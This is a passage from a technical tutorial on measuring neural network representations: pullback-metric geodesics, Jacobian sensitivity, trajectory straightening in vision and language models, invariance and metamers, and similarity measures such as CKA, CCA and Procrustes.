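The result also depends on the sample of inputs. If Σ is computed only from the vectors being compared, whitening makes any linearly independent set mutually perpendicular. The pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) then has a cosine of 0, and so does the stretched pair (1, 0) and (1, 10). Seven weekday averages in a space of thousands of dimensions would almost certainly become equally far apart, and the loop would be gone. Whitening is useful only when Σ is computed from far more inputs than there are coordinates.

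### Measuring distance by the decoder's output

A different approach measures a step in the representation by the change it causes in the output. Suppose a decoder f turns a latent code z into an output, and let J be its Jacobian at z. A small step v moves the output by about Jv, which has squared length (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix

G = JᵀJ

is the pullback metric. It varies from place to place, so the length of a path γ(t) through the latent space is an integral over its small steps:

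L(γ) = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt

The length of a path between two codes is defined here as the length of the decoded path in the output space. The geodesic distance between the codes is the length of the shortest such path, called a geodesic.

For example, let f(z) = (cos πz, sin πz) for z between 0 and 1, which traces a half-circle of radius 1. The codes 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally spaced and decode to one end of the half-circle, its top and its other end. The Jacobian has length π everywhere, so G = π², and each half of the path has length π × 0.5 = π/2.

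Suppose we relabel each code z as w = z² and adjust the decoder to match, so that it outputs (cos π√w, sin π√w). The three codes become 0, 0.25 and 1, so the middle code is now three times as far from 1 as from 0. But G has changed to π²/(4w), and the length from w = a to w = b is the integral of π/(2√w), which is π(√b − √a). This is π/2 both from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 1. The decoder still traces the same half-circle, so the lengths along it cannot depend on the labels.

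### Which quantities survive retraining

In practice, the relabelling happens when someone retrains the model. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) show this with data on gene activity in cells in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. The clusters were similar after each retraining, but the distances between them changed considerably, so a biologist could not safely conclude from one run that two cell types were closely related.

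Their theorem compares two models that generate exactly the same distribution of data. It assumes smooth decoders and four further conditions:

- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The decoder is injective, so that no two codes give the same output.
- The decoder's Jacobian has full column rank, so that every small step in the latent space changes the output.
- All decoders under comparison trace out the same surface.

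Under these assumptions, one can translate codes from model a into codes of model b by decoding with a and inverting the decoder of b. Since both decoders trace the same surface, the translation preserves every measurement made along it. The identifiable quantities include geodesic distances, angles, volumes and curvature. (The relabelled half-circle breaks the smoothness assumption at w = 0, where G is infinite, but the lengths remain finite.)

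The latent coordinates are not identifiable, and in general neither are the straight-line distances between codes. Straight-line distances agree with distances along the surface, up to a common scale, only if G is the same everywhere, which requires the surface to have zero intrinsic curvature. Intrinsic curvature is the kind that prevents a surface from being flattened without stretching, so a sphere has it but a rolled-up sheet of paper does not.

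The decoder must also spread its codes evenly over the surface, which some training penalties encourage. Zero curvature alone is not enough. The half-circle has no intrinsic curvature, because one can straighten it like a piece of wire, but replacing z with z² still changed the gaps.

Syrota and colleagues tested the theorem by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. On handwritten digits, with a decoder that met all four conditions, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances (t = −8.64). The same was true for photographs of faces (t = −22.33), although that decoder was not guaranteed to be injective. Both p-values in their table are 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances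 vary less, and the data gave no reason to reject it.

The t-values probably overstate the evidence, because all 100 ratios come from the same 30 models and so are not independent. Syrota and colleagues also computed geodesics with an ensemble of eight decoders, and averaging over them may have made the geodesic distances steadier.

A distance can be identifiable without being informative. Syrota and colleagues mention the rule that assigns distance 1 to any two different codes. Every retrained model satisfies this rule, but the distance does not measure how similar the codes are.

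### The choices that remain

The pullback metric depends on how we measure distance in the output space, and no theorem determines that choice. On the half-circle, the arc between codes 0 and 0.25 is as long as the arc between 0.25 and 0.5. If we record the first output coordinate in centimetres and the second in millimetres, the arcs have lengths of about 7.1 and 3.1. This is the same tenfold stretch as in the first example, now applied to the output. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, and that an explicit choice is better than a hidden one. Their argument is convincing for physical measurements but less so for photographs, where moving an object slightly to one side can change thousands of pixels.

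Many layers of interest have no decoder, so Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, use the rest of the network as one. For a classifier, they measure distance between its logits, the raw scores for each class. The Fisher metric, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change, is an alternative, but trained classifiers tend to give nearly the same output for all images of a class, so its distances within a class are almost zero. For an encoder trained without labels, they train a new classification head on top, so the distances depend on the labels chosen for that head.

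These substitutes may violate the assumptions of the theorem. If a layer has 512 coordinates and the classifier has 10 logits, J is a 10 by 512 matrix and G has rank at most 10. Steps in at least 502 independent directions then have length zero, so the third condition fails. A language model outputs a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the number of outputs is not an obstacle, but nobody has shown that the map from a middle layer to those scores is injective.

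Finding geodesics also takes a lot of computation, because each distance requires a search for the shortest path. Yu and colleagues avoid the search by decoding a few points along the straight line between two codes and adding up the changes from each decoded point to the next. On 100 images each from MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, this shortcut ranked pairs almost exactly as the full computation did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.00. They then described each image by its approximate geodesic distances to a few reference images. These descriptions matched images between two separately trained autoencoders more accurately than descriptions based on cosines.

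The shortest path may also run through parts of the latent space that contain no data, where training has barely constrained the decoder. To avoid this, Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, train a second network to move any code to the nearest point on the latent manifold, then search only for paths that stay close to the manifold. The user still has to decide whether to measure those paths by the straight-line distance between codes or by the pullback metric.

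## How does a representation respond when the input changes?

Smoothness, invariance and equivariance describe how a representation responds when its input changes, so testing them requires either a derivative or an altered input. The distances between weekday vectors are measured on unaltered inputs, so they do not show what happens to the vector for "Monday" when someone misspells the word, moves it to another sentence or replaces it with "Tuesday".

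### What one number hides about a Jacobian

Let J be the Jacobian of an encoder f at an input x. A small step v in the input moves the representation by about Jv. Steps of equal length in every direction form a small sphere around x, and J turns this sphere into an ellipsoid. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which J stretches the sphere along the axes of the ellipsoid. Researchers usually summarise them in one of these ways:

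- The Frobenius norm, in terms of the singular values, is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).
- The largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which J can lengthen a step.
- The effective rank is (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). It equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one of them dominates.

For example, J = diag(3, 0.1) multiplies a change in the first input coordinate by 3 and a change in the second by 0.1. A step of 0.01 along the first coordinate moves the representation by 0.03, while the same step along the second moves it by 0.001. The Frobenius norm of J is 3.00 to two decimal places, and it would still be 3.00 if the second coordinate had no effect.

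| Jacobian | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0.1) | 3.00 | 3 | 1.07 |
| diag(2.12, 2.12) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 2 |
| diag(3, 3) | 4.24 | 3 | 2 |
| diag(30, 1) | 30.02 | 30 | 1.07 |

The Jacobian diag(3, 0.1) is much more sensitive in one direction than in the other. Yet it has almost the same Frobenius norm as diag(2.12, 2.12) and the same largest singular value as diag(3, 3), which are both equally sensitive in all directions. It also has the same effective rank as diag(30, 1), which is ten times as sensitive. An audit should therefore report at least the largest singular value and the effective rank, and preferably all the singular values.

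These numbers also all depend on the representation's coordinates, which are arbitrary. For example, halving every vector halves the Frobenius norm. Dividing the norm by a typical distance between representations corrects for this uniform scaling, but not for stretching a single coordinate. Multiplying the second output coordinate by 30 turns diag(3, 0.1) into diag(3, 3), which raises the effective rank from 1.07 to 2.

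### Estimating it without writing it down

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so the Jacobian J of an encoder with 768 output coordinates has about 116 million entries. Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute gradients during training, can compute the product Jv for a chosen direction v without building J. If v is a random unit vector in an input space with M coordinates, the squared length of Jv is on average the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by M. Averaging this squared length over many random directions and multiplying by M therefore estimates the squared norm.

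Power iteration finds σ₁ by starting from any direction and repeatedly multiplying it by JᵀJ. It works better than sampling random directions, because few of those point along the most sensitive axis. For J = diag(3, 0.1), each multiplication scales the first coordinate by 900 times as much as the second, so a single round turns almost any starting direction towards the first axis.

Without access to gradients, one can use the finite difference (f(x + εv) − f(x)) / ε with a small ε. If ε is too large, the result averages over bends in f, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference.

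A change in a random direction in pixel space usually looks like static, which no camera records as a change between pictures. In the pictures of the man turning his head, only one direction out of 2.8 million corresponds to the turn. Measuring smoothness along the learned manifold therefore requires v to be a realistic change, such as the difference between two successive frames.

### Lipschitz constants

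A Jacobian describes the neighbourhood of a single input. A global Lipschitz constant covers all of them. It is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. A local Lipschitz constant makes the same promise only for pairs within a small ball around one input. As the ball shrinks, the local constant approaches σ₁ at that input, provided the Jacobian varies continuously. If the inputs fill a region without gaps or dents, the global constant is the highest value that σ₁ reaches anywhere in the region.

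Nobody can check every input, so in practice people take the largest σ₁ in a sample. This gives only a lower bound, because an input outside the sample may have a larger σ₁. Suppose f is 0 up to t = 0.500, rises linearly to 1 at t = 0.501 and stays there. Its steepest slope is 1,000. If we sample 100 random values of t between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one falls on the rise is about 10%. If none does, every sampled slope is zero and the function looks flat. A finite difference over a step of 0.1 that spans the rise gives a slope of 10, a hundredth of the true maximum. Such steep places may be common between familiar inputs, like the abrupt changes that Gupta and colleagues found between the weekdays.

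Multiplying the largest singular values of the layers gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but this bound can be far too high. For example, a layer diag(3, 0.1) followed by a layer diag(0.1, 3) has a bound of 3 × 3 = 9, but together the two layers multiply every input by 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3. The true constant lies between the largest value found by sampling and the product of the singular values, and the gap between these two can be very wide for deep networks.

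### The curvature of a trajectory

A video or a sentence supplies realistic changes in order. The network's vectors x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for successive frames or words form a trajectory, with steps vₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ. Studies of straightness define curvature as the angle between successive steps:

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

They then average the angle between successive steps over the sequence. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give an angle of 0 degrees, and (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 90 degrees. On the circle of evenly spaced weekdays, the path turns by 360/7, or about 51 degrees, at each day.

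In a high-dimensional space, steps in unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the angle between successive steps of a random walk averages about 90 degrees. If the points themselves are unrelated, as when frames are shuffled, the average is about 120 degrees, because each point ends one step and begins the next, which makes successive steps partly opposed. An average of 100 degrees is therefore lower than shuffled frames would give, but it does not indicate a smooth path.

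The angle depends on the sampling rate too. Taking every second day round the circle doubles it to 103 degrees. More frequent sampling lowers the angle on a smooth curve but can raise it on a noisy one, because the steps soon become smaller than the noise. Stretching or shrinking one coordinate can also change the angle. Successive steps of (1, 1) and (1, −1) make an angle of 90 degrees, but shrinking the second coordinate tenfold reduces it to 11 degrees.

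The angle does not depend on the length of the steps, so it does not show how far the representation moves. If an encoder gives every frame the same vector, every step has zero length and the angle is undefined. This matters when the angle is used as a training target. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026), which trains an encoder to keep trajectories straight, warns that the model is likely to collapse to a constant without further safeguards.

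Some papers apply the same formula to one word's path through the layers of a network, which gives a different quantity. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) computes both. For the path through the layers, it also computes the ratio of the path's length to the straight-line distance between its ends, which is 1 for a straight path and 1.57 for a half-circle. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compared such paths with 1,000 random ones per word and found that the real paths had more angles below 80 degrees and more above 100. Angles between random steps cluster around 90 degrees, so the result shows that the layers do not move a word at random, but not that they move it smoothly.

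### Straightening in image and video models

The interest in straightness comes from vision science. In 2019, psychologists found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in raw pixels, perhaps because a straight path is easier to extrapolate. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, looked for the same effect in image networks from about 2022 and earlier. The output trajectories of ordinary classifiers were instead more curved than the pixel trajectories, both in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and in vision transformers.

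Adversarial training trains a classifier on images altered slightly to cause errors. In every network trained this way, a video's frames followed a straighter path at the output than in the network's ordinary counterpart, and in most networks the path was also straighter than in the pixels. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more also classified attacked images more accurately. Networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts did not straighten videos in the same way, so robustness in general does not explain the effect.

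On videos from outside the training data, an adversarially trained network also gave the correct label a steadier probability from frame to frame than an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture. Harrington and colleagues use low curvature as an easily computed proxy for this steadiness. However, the comparison involves only one pair of networks, and adversarial training could have produced both the straightness and the steadiness without one causing the other. The researchers also argue that straightness is undesirable in a network that outlines the objects in each frame, since its output has to follow every movement.

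Newer encoders still differ widely. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) compared encoders on the first 50 frames of DAVIS videos. Representations from CropMAE and the popular image encoder DINOv2 traced jagged paths, while those from the paper's own model, CroBo, traced a smooth one.

A path can be smooth without being straight. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) examined V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. They took 16 vectors from each 32-frame clip and reduced them to three dimensions with principal component analysis. In the deeper layers, the points formed smooth curves along which the height of the camera changed gradually. These plots are weaker evidence of smoothness than they seem, because even a random walk in thousands of dimensions looks like a smooth arc after this reduction.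 The camera's height also changes gradually with time, so it would vary gradually along any path that keeps the frames in order. Measuring the angles between successive steps in the full space would show how smooth the paths are.

### Straightening in language models

In language models, the trajectory runs from token to token at a fixed layer. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) measured the curvature of this trajectory in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Curvature fell from the early layers to a minimum near the middle, around layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and this pattern developed during training.

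They then tested whether the model predicts more confidently when the trajectory is straighter. They measured confidence by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p the model gives to possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if one token is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely. They measured curvature at each token by averaging the last three angles of the trajectory. Higher curvature went with higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

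To test for a causal link, King and colleagues pushed a token's vector in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's vector, 300 times in different directions. When they pushed within the plane of the two most recent steps, entropy reliably increased with curvature. Pushes in random directions of the whole space, or along the main directions of variation in the data, showed no reliable relation. The researchers conclude that the model depends on curvature only along its own path. But a random push in GPT-2 XL changes 1,600 coordinates at once, and most of these may affect entropy for reasons unrelated to curvature, which could hide a real relation.

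King and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on curvature. Entropy fell slightly, and validation loss stayed about the same. It is still unknown whether the models' confidence became more accurate or only higher.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Li and colleagues studied how straightness changes within a single long input to the open-weight model Gemma-2-27B. They defined straightening as the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later layer. On 600 passages of ordinary prose, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25, and it shrank when they shuffled the words.

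In their main experiment, Hosseini and colleagues assigned common words to the squares of a 6 by 6 grid and gave the model the words along a random walk, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. After a long walk, the model favoured valid neighbours, and its path over five new test words had become straighter by 0.75 standard deviations. Across five context lengths, straightening and the model's preference for valid neighbours rose together, with a correlation of 0.87, but any two measures that both rise across five points will correlate highly, almost regardless of the cause. A better test used a hidden grid in which each square could produce any of four words. The walk left out certain word pairs, and the model's path over those unseen pairs still straightened by 0.6 standard deviations, which memorised pairs cannot explain.

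The effect disappeared in question-and-answer tasks. When the model was given examples such as countries with their capitals, the path over the fixed formatting between question and answer grew straighter with each example. The path over the answer did not change (p = 0.72), even though the analysis included only cases where the model answered correctly. With riddles, the path over the answer became less straight by a full standard deviation after eight examples. Straightness in this model therefore seems to accompany the continuation of a predictable sequence, and is not a general sign that the model has understood the task. Using it as a quality score would have lowered the ratings of the riddle answers.

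### Does a well-spread cloud predict what an encoder can do?

Many common measures assess only how evenly representations fill their space, not how they respond to changes in the input. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) compared such measures with the Jacobian in 26 pretrained image encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, VICReg and supervised classifiers.

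Their task tests binding, the ability to represent which shape is where. A query picture shows two shapes side by side, for example a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The encoder receives four candidates in other colours. One has the same shapes in the same places, two have them swapped, and one shows the same shape twice. The encoder's choice is the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the query's vector. With four candidates, random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

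They computed the cloud's variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along its D principal directions. Isotropy is 1 − λ₁/Σλ, the share of variance outside the main direction. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / (DΣλ²), is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions. With two variances of 3 and 1, isotropy is 0.25 and the participation ratio is 0.8. They also calculated isotropy for small neighbourhoods. They estimated the Jacobian's effective rank from 32 random perpendicular directions at each of 100 photographs.

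| Measure | Correlation with binding accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the cloud | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Isotropy of the cloud | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Isotropy of small neighbourhoods | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Effective rank of the Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| The same, before training (on noise images) | −0.16 | 0.45 |

Chung and Kim also gave the encoders an easier test, which measured how well cosine distance separated pairs of pictures with the same arrangement from pairs with different arrangements. Effective rank and the score on this test together explained 78% of the variation in binding accuracy, or 71% when Chung and Kim predicted each encoder's accuracy using data from the other 25.

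The contrast between the cloud and the Jacobian is less certain than these figures suggest. The three encoders that bind best, Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV, also have the three highest effective ranks, and they are the only ones built on the ResNet-50 architecture. Without them, the correlation in the published figures drops from 0.69 to about 0.46. Chung and Kim repeated their measurement with noise images instead of photographs and got a correlation of 0.62, which drops to about 0.06 without those three encoders. They attribute the high ranks of Barlow Twins and VICReg to training objectives that decorrelate the output coordinates. But SwAV has a different kind of objective and the highest rank, so the architecture may be responsible. Untrained networks of all types had similar ranks, but the architecture could still affect how rank changes during training.

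The effective rank also cannot exceed 32, the number of probe directions, and the ResNet-50 encoders are already at about 29 or 30. Two encoders near this limit could differ greatly in the unprobed directions.

Binding accuracy is hard to interpret because 21 of the 26 encoders scored below 25%. Several versions of CLIP chose correctly in about 13% of the 500 trials, which is too low to be explained by bad luck. Something must have biased them towards the wrong candidates, possibly an accidental similarity in colour. Differences among these encoders may therefore reflect the strength of that bias rather than how well they bind. A low score also does not prove that the information is missing, since Chung and Kim did not train a probe to detect it.

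The isotropy of the cloud is between 0.89 and 0.94 for 23 of the 26 encoders, so it varies too little to predict much. With so few encoders, a measured correlation of 0.10 is also compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.47. Chung and Kim limit the claim to binding and say that the geometry of the cloud remains informative for classification and retrieval.

Their evidence from photographs avoids some of these problems. They tested 13 versions of CLIP with the same objective on SugarCrepe, where a model must tell a correct caption from a subtly wrong one. Effective rank correlated with accuracy at 0.69 (p = 0.009), and at 0.70 after they controlled for architecture and accuracy on ordinary classification. This suggests that sensitivity to many independent changes is associated with a grasp of composition, at least within one family of models.

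### Scoring invariance and equivariance

High sensitivity is a fault when the change should not matter. To score invariance, we apply a nuisance change T, such as a new background, and divide the distance the representation moves by the typical distance between different inputs x and x′:

invariance score = average ‖f(Tx) − f(x)‖ / average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

A score of 0 means that the change does not affect the representation, and a score of 1 means that it moves the representation as far as replacing the input with another would. As with the Jacobian, the division removes the arbitrary scale of the vectors but not the effect of a stretch.

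The average in the denominator can hide confusion between close neighbours. On the weekday circle, adjacent days are only 0.87 apart, so if a change of sentence moves each vector by 0.6, a shift from Monday towards Tuesday ends nearer to Tuesday. The score may still seem acceptable at 0.41, because the average distance between two different days is 1.46. It is safer to report the movement relative to the nearest different input as well.

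If a change should have a regular effect, the right test is an equivariance error, which compares the new vector with a prediction. Let R be a map, usually linear, that is meant to reproduce the effect of T on the representations:

equivariance error = average ‖f(Tx) − R f(x)‖ / average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Suppose T replaces each day with the next. On the evenly spaced circle, every vector moves by 0.87, so the invariance score is 0.87/1.46, or 0.59. If R is a rotation by 51 degrees, the equivariance error is 0. If R leaves every vector in place, the two formulas are identical.

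A fair test of the map R would fit it on some sentences or pairs of days and measure the error on others. Seven weekday averages in thousands of dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some linear map sends each one exactly to whatever vector we choose. If we fitted and tested R on those same seven averages, the error would be zero even if the days lay in no order.

Straightness is a special case of equivariance. If R adds the same vector every time, repeating the change moves the representation along a straight line. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) links the curvature measure to attempts to train networks in which natural changes become linear. The alternative is to train the network to ignore the changes, so that its representation is invariant. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations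 by straightening image sequences* (2024) compared the two approaches on sequences of handwritten digits undergoing changes such as rotation. In the straightened representation, sequences with the same digit and type of change were closer to parallel than in the invariant one, and the representation as a whole used more dimensions. The straightened network would be penalised on an invariance score because its representation moves when the input changes, even though this movement makes the change readable.

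A low invariance score also provides little information about the unaltered inputs. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) makes this point about data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each input. Augmentation may bring the copies of each image together, but this does not determine how it rearranges the original images relative to one another.

### Excessive invariance and metamers

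An encoder that records only the number of characters in a sentence gives "Monday" and "monday" the same vector and places sentences of different lengths far apart, so its score for invariance to capital letters is a perfect 0. But it also gives "She left on Monday" and "She left on Sunday" the same vector. Ignoring changes that should matter is called excessive invariance. The score's denominator does not reveal this problem, because a typical pair of inputs differs in many ways at once.

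Each invariance score therefore needs a paired sensitivity test, which computes the same ratio for a change of similar size that should matter, here a different day in the same sentence. A good encoder scores low for the nuisance change and high for the meaningful one. The character counter scores 0 on both. Chung and Kim's binding task works as a sensitivity test of this kind. In the examples they display, DINOv2 and MAE often gave cosine similarities above 0.97 between the query and both the correct picture and the swapped ones.

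Such a test finds only the failures that someone has thought of, whereas model metamers can reveal unexpected ones. A metamer is an artificial input whose activations at a chosen layer match those of a real input, although the two may look quite different. To make one, a researcher starts with, for instance, random noise and repeatedly adjusts it until the activations match. People then try to recognise the result. If they cannot, the layer has matching activations for two inputs that people immediately tell apart.

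*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the main experiment, which Feather and colleagues published in 2023. They made metamers for more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers remained fairly recognisable. Those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance (about 6%). The same happened with two speech networks, where people chose from 793 words. Of the remedies they tried, adversarial training helped most, but no network's metamers became fully recognisable.

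The result shows that some equivalent inputs are unrecognisable, but it doesn't show that most are. Many inputs match the reference, and the search method affects which one is found. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made metamers for several networks together, switching between networks every few steps. These could look natural even for late layers, while metamers for a single network remained unrecognisable. Much of the strangeness therefore seems to come from peculiarities of individual networks.

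*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to look for images that are far from a reference image but leave the network's response nearly unchanged. When the search targeted late layers of ordinary networks, other networks classified the resulting images much more accurately than metamers, even though the images were farther from the original in pixels. A larger change in pixels therefore does not always mean a greater loss of meaning. Only networks classified the images, so the result does not show how well people would recognise them.

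### Rating augmentations before training

Someone who trains an encoder without labels has to decide which input alterations it should ignore, and normally finds out whether the choice was good only after a full training run. *Geometric Stability of Representation Manifolds as a Training-Free Diagnostic*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes a check that requires no training. The method passes original and altered images through a strong existing encoder, then uses Procrustes analysis to find the rigid motion that best aligns the two sets of representations. The remaining mismatch, called the residual, measures how much the alteration has distorted the geometry.

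The residual is, in effect, an equivariance error in which R must be a rigid motion, so it differs from an invariance score. If brightening the images shifts every vector by (5, 0), the invariance score is positive but the residual is zero, because a single shift undoes the change.

The paper reports a statistically significant relationship between small distortion and the preservation of meaning in the representations. Statistical significance does not measure how strong the relationship is, or show whether choosing augmentations for small distortion leads to better encoders. The paper also examines cases where geometric closeness is no longer accompanied by the ability to tell individual images apart. In a hypothetical case, the images form two clusters 100 units apart, with the members of each cluster about 1 unit from one another. An augmentation that scrambles the members within each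 cluster hardly changes the overall shape, so the residual is small relative to the cloud, but no one could match an altered image to its original.

The ratings also depend on the training of the encoder that supplies them. If the encoder was trained to ignore colour, changes of colour will cause little distortion, even if colour matters for the new purpose.

The person running the audit has to decide which input changes should not matter, because the data do not label some changes as nuisances and others as meaningful. A photograph of a coin still shows the same coin when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. The decision should be stated next to the score. Chung and Kim decided that colour should not matter and position should. An encoder that pairs pictures by colour fails their test, but it might be better for a shop whose customers search for red shoes.

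## How are two representation spaces compared?

To find out whether a retrained network has the same weekday loop, we compare two representation matrices, X and Y, one from each network. Both networks receive the same n inputs, so the rows of X and Y correspond, but the columns do not, because the fifth coordinate of one network, for example, has no particular relation to the fifth coordinate of the other. Subtracting Y from X is therefore usually meaningless, even if the matrices have the same size.

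A similarity measure must disregard some differences between representations and detect others. Klabunde and colleagues describe a hierarchy of transformations that a measure might disregard. Reordering the coordinates is a special case of an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), which is itself a special case of an invertible linear map, which may also stretch the space. The transformations a measure should disregard depend on the representation. For example, if the first axis of a word embedding runs from "dark" to "bright", even a rotation destroys that axis's meaning.

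### Comparing distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brains with models even though the two share no neurons. For each representation, RSA computes a matrix of dissimilarities between n inputs and lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal (21 for the seven days of the week). It then correlates the two lists. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) gives the traditional choice as Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its position in the sorted list.

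For example, the Euclidean distances between the three vectors a = (1, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1) are 1 (a to c), 2 (a to b) and 2.24 (b to c). Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes these to 10, 2 and 10.2. The two shortest distances swap ranks, so the rank correlation between the original and stretched distances is 0.5. Rotating the vectors or doubling them all would have kept the correlation at 1.

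Neighbour overlap uses only the nearest inputs. If N(X, i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in X, then

neighbour overlap = average over i of |N(X, i) ∩ N(Y, i)| / k

The overlap doesn't change if two distant clusters move farther apart, because each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. It therefore measures large-scale shape poorly but suits retrieval, where only the top results matter.

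### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. One first subtracts each column's mean, then treats the two n by n Gram matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

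All norms here are Frobenius norms. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if Y is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of X. Other versions replace the inner product with a similarity that decreases with distance. In most experiments, Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with these and with the linear version, which became the standard.

The formula depends heavily on variance. Let λᵢ be the variances of X along its principal directions and μⱼ those of Y, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the matching patterns of values across the inputs, scaled to length 1. Then

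CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Agreement between a direction of X and a direction of Y counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives every direction the same weight. It finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats this with sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. A common summary score is the average of the squared correlations.

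Because the search can undo any invertible linear map, applying one to a representation does not change the score. This seems right when the next layer can compensate for any stretching, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent coordinates as there are inputs. For example, the seven weekday averages would match seven random vectors perfectly.

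Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale carries information, because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores stretching discards this similarity.

Two variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) take some account of variance. SVCCA first discards the principal components with the least variance, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the total. PWCCA weights each canonical correlation by how much its direction contributes to the original neurons. These weights depend on the individual neurons, so even a rotation can change the score.

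### Procrustes distance

Procrustes analysis, which the augmentation ratings also used, can compare two networks by rotating one cloud onto the other and measuring what is left:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q

To compute the Procrustes distance between representation matrices X and Y, one centres both, adds columns of zeros to the narrower one, and takes the singular value decomposition YᵀX = USVᵀ. The orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖X − YQ‖ is UVᵀ, and the squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …), where the sᵢ are the singular values. Dividing each matrix by its norm beforehand removes differences in scale. One can then report the angle whose cosine is (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

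This distance, unlike the usual CKA, RSA and CCA scores, obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. This matters when researchers cluster many networks. To see how CKA can violate the inequality, let p and q be two uncorrelated columns with mean 0 and length 1. The CKA between (p) and (p, q) is 0.71, as is the CKA between (p, q) and (q), but the CKA between (p) and (q) is 0. If 1 − CKA is used as a distance, (p) and (q) are each 0.29 from (p, q) but 1 from each other. The angle whose cosine is the CKA does obey the inequality, and in this example the distances become 45, 45 and 90 degrees.

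Williams and colleagues also connect Procrustes distance to CCA. Whitening both representations before rotating them makes the distance depend only on their canonical correlations, and partial whitening gives measures between the two. More flexible alignments need more inputs because they can fit chance patterns in the sample. For one measure that flattens a network's image layers into very long vectors, the distance was still rising at 10,000 images.

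| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Weighs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | Yes | Yes | No | The order of the distances, which the high-variance directions mostly determine |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | High-variance directions, by the product of their variances |
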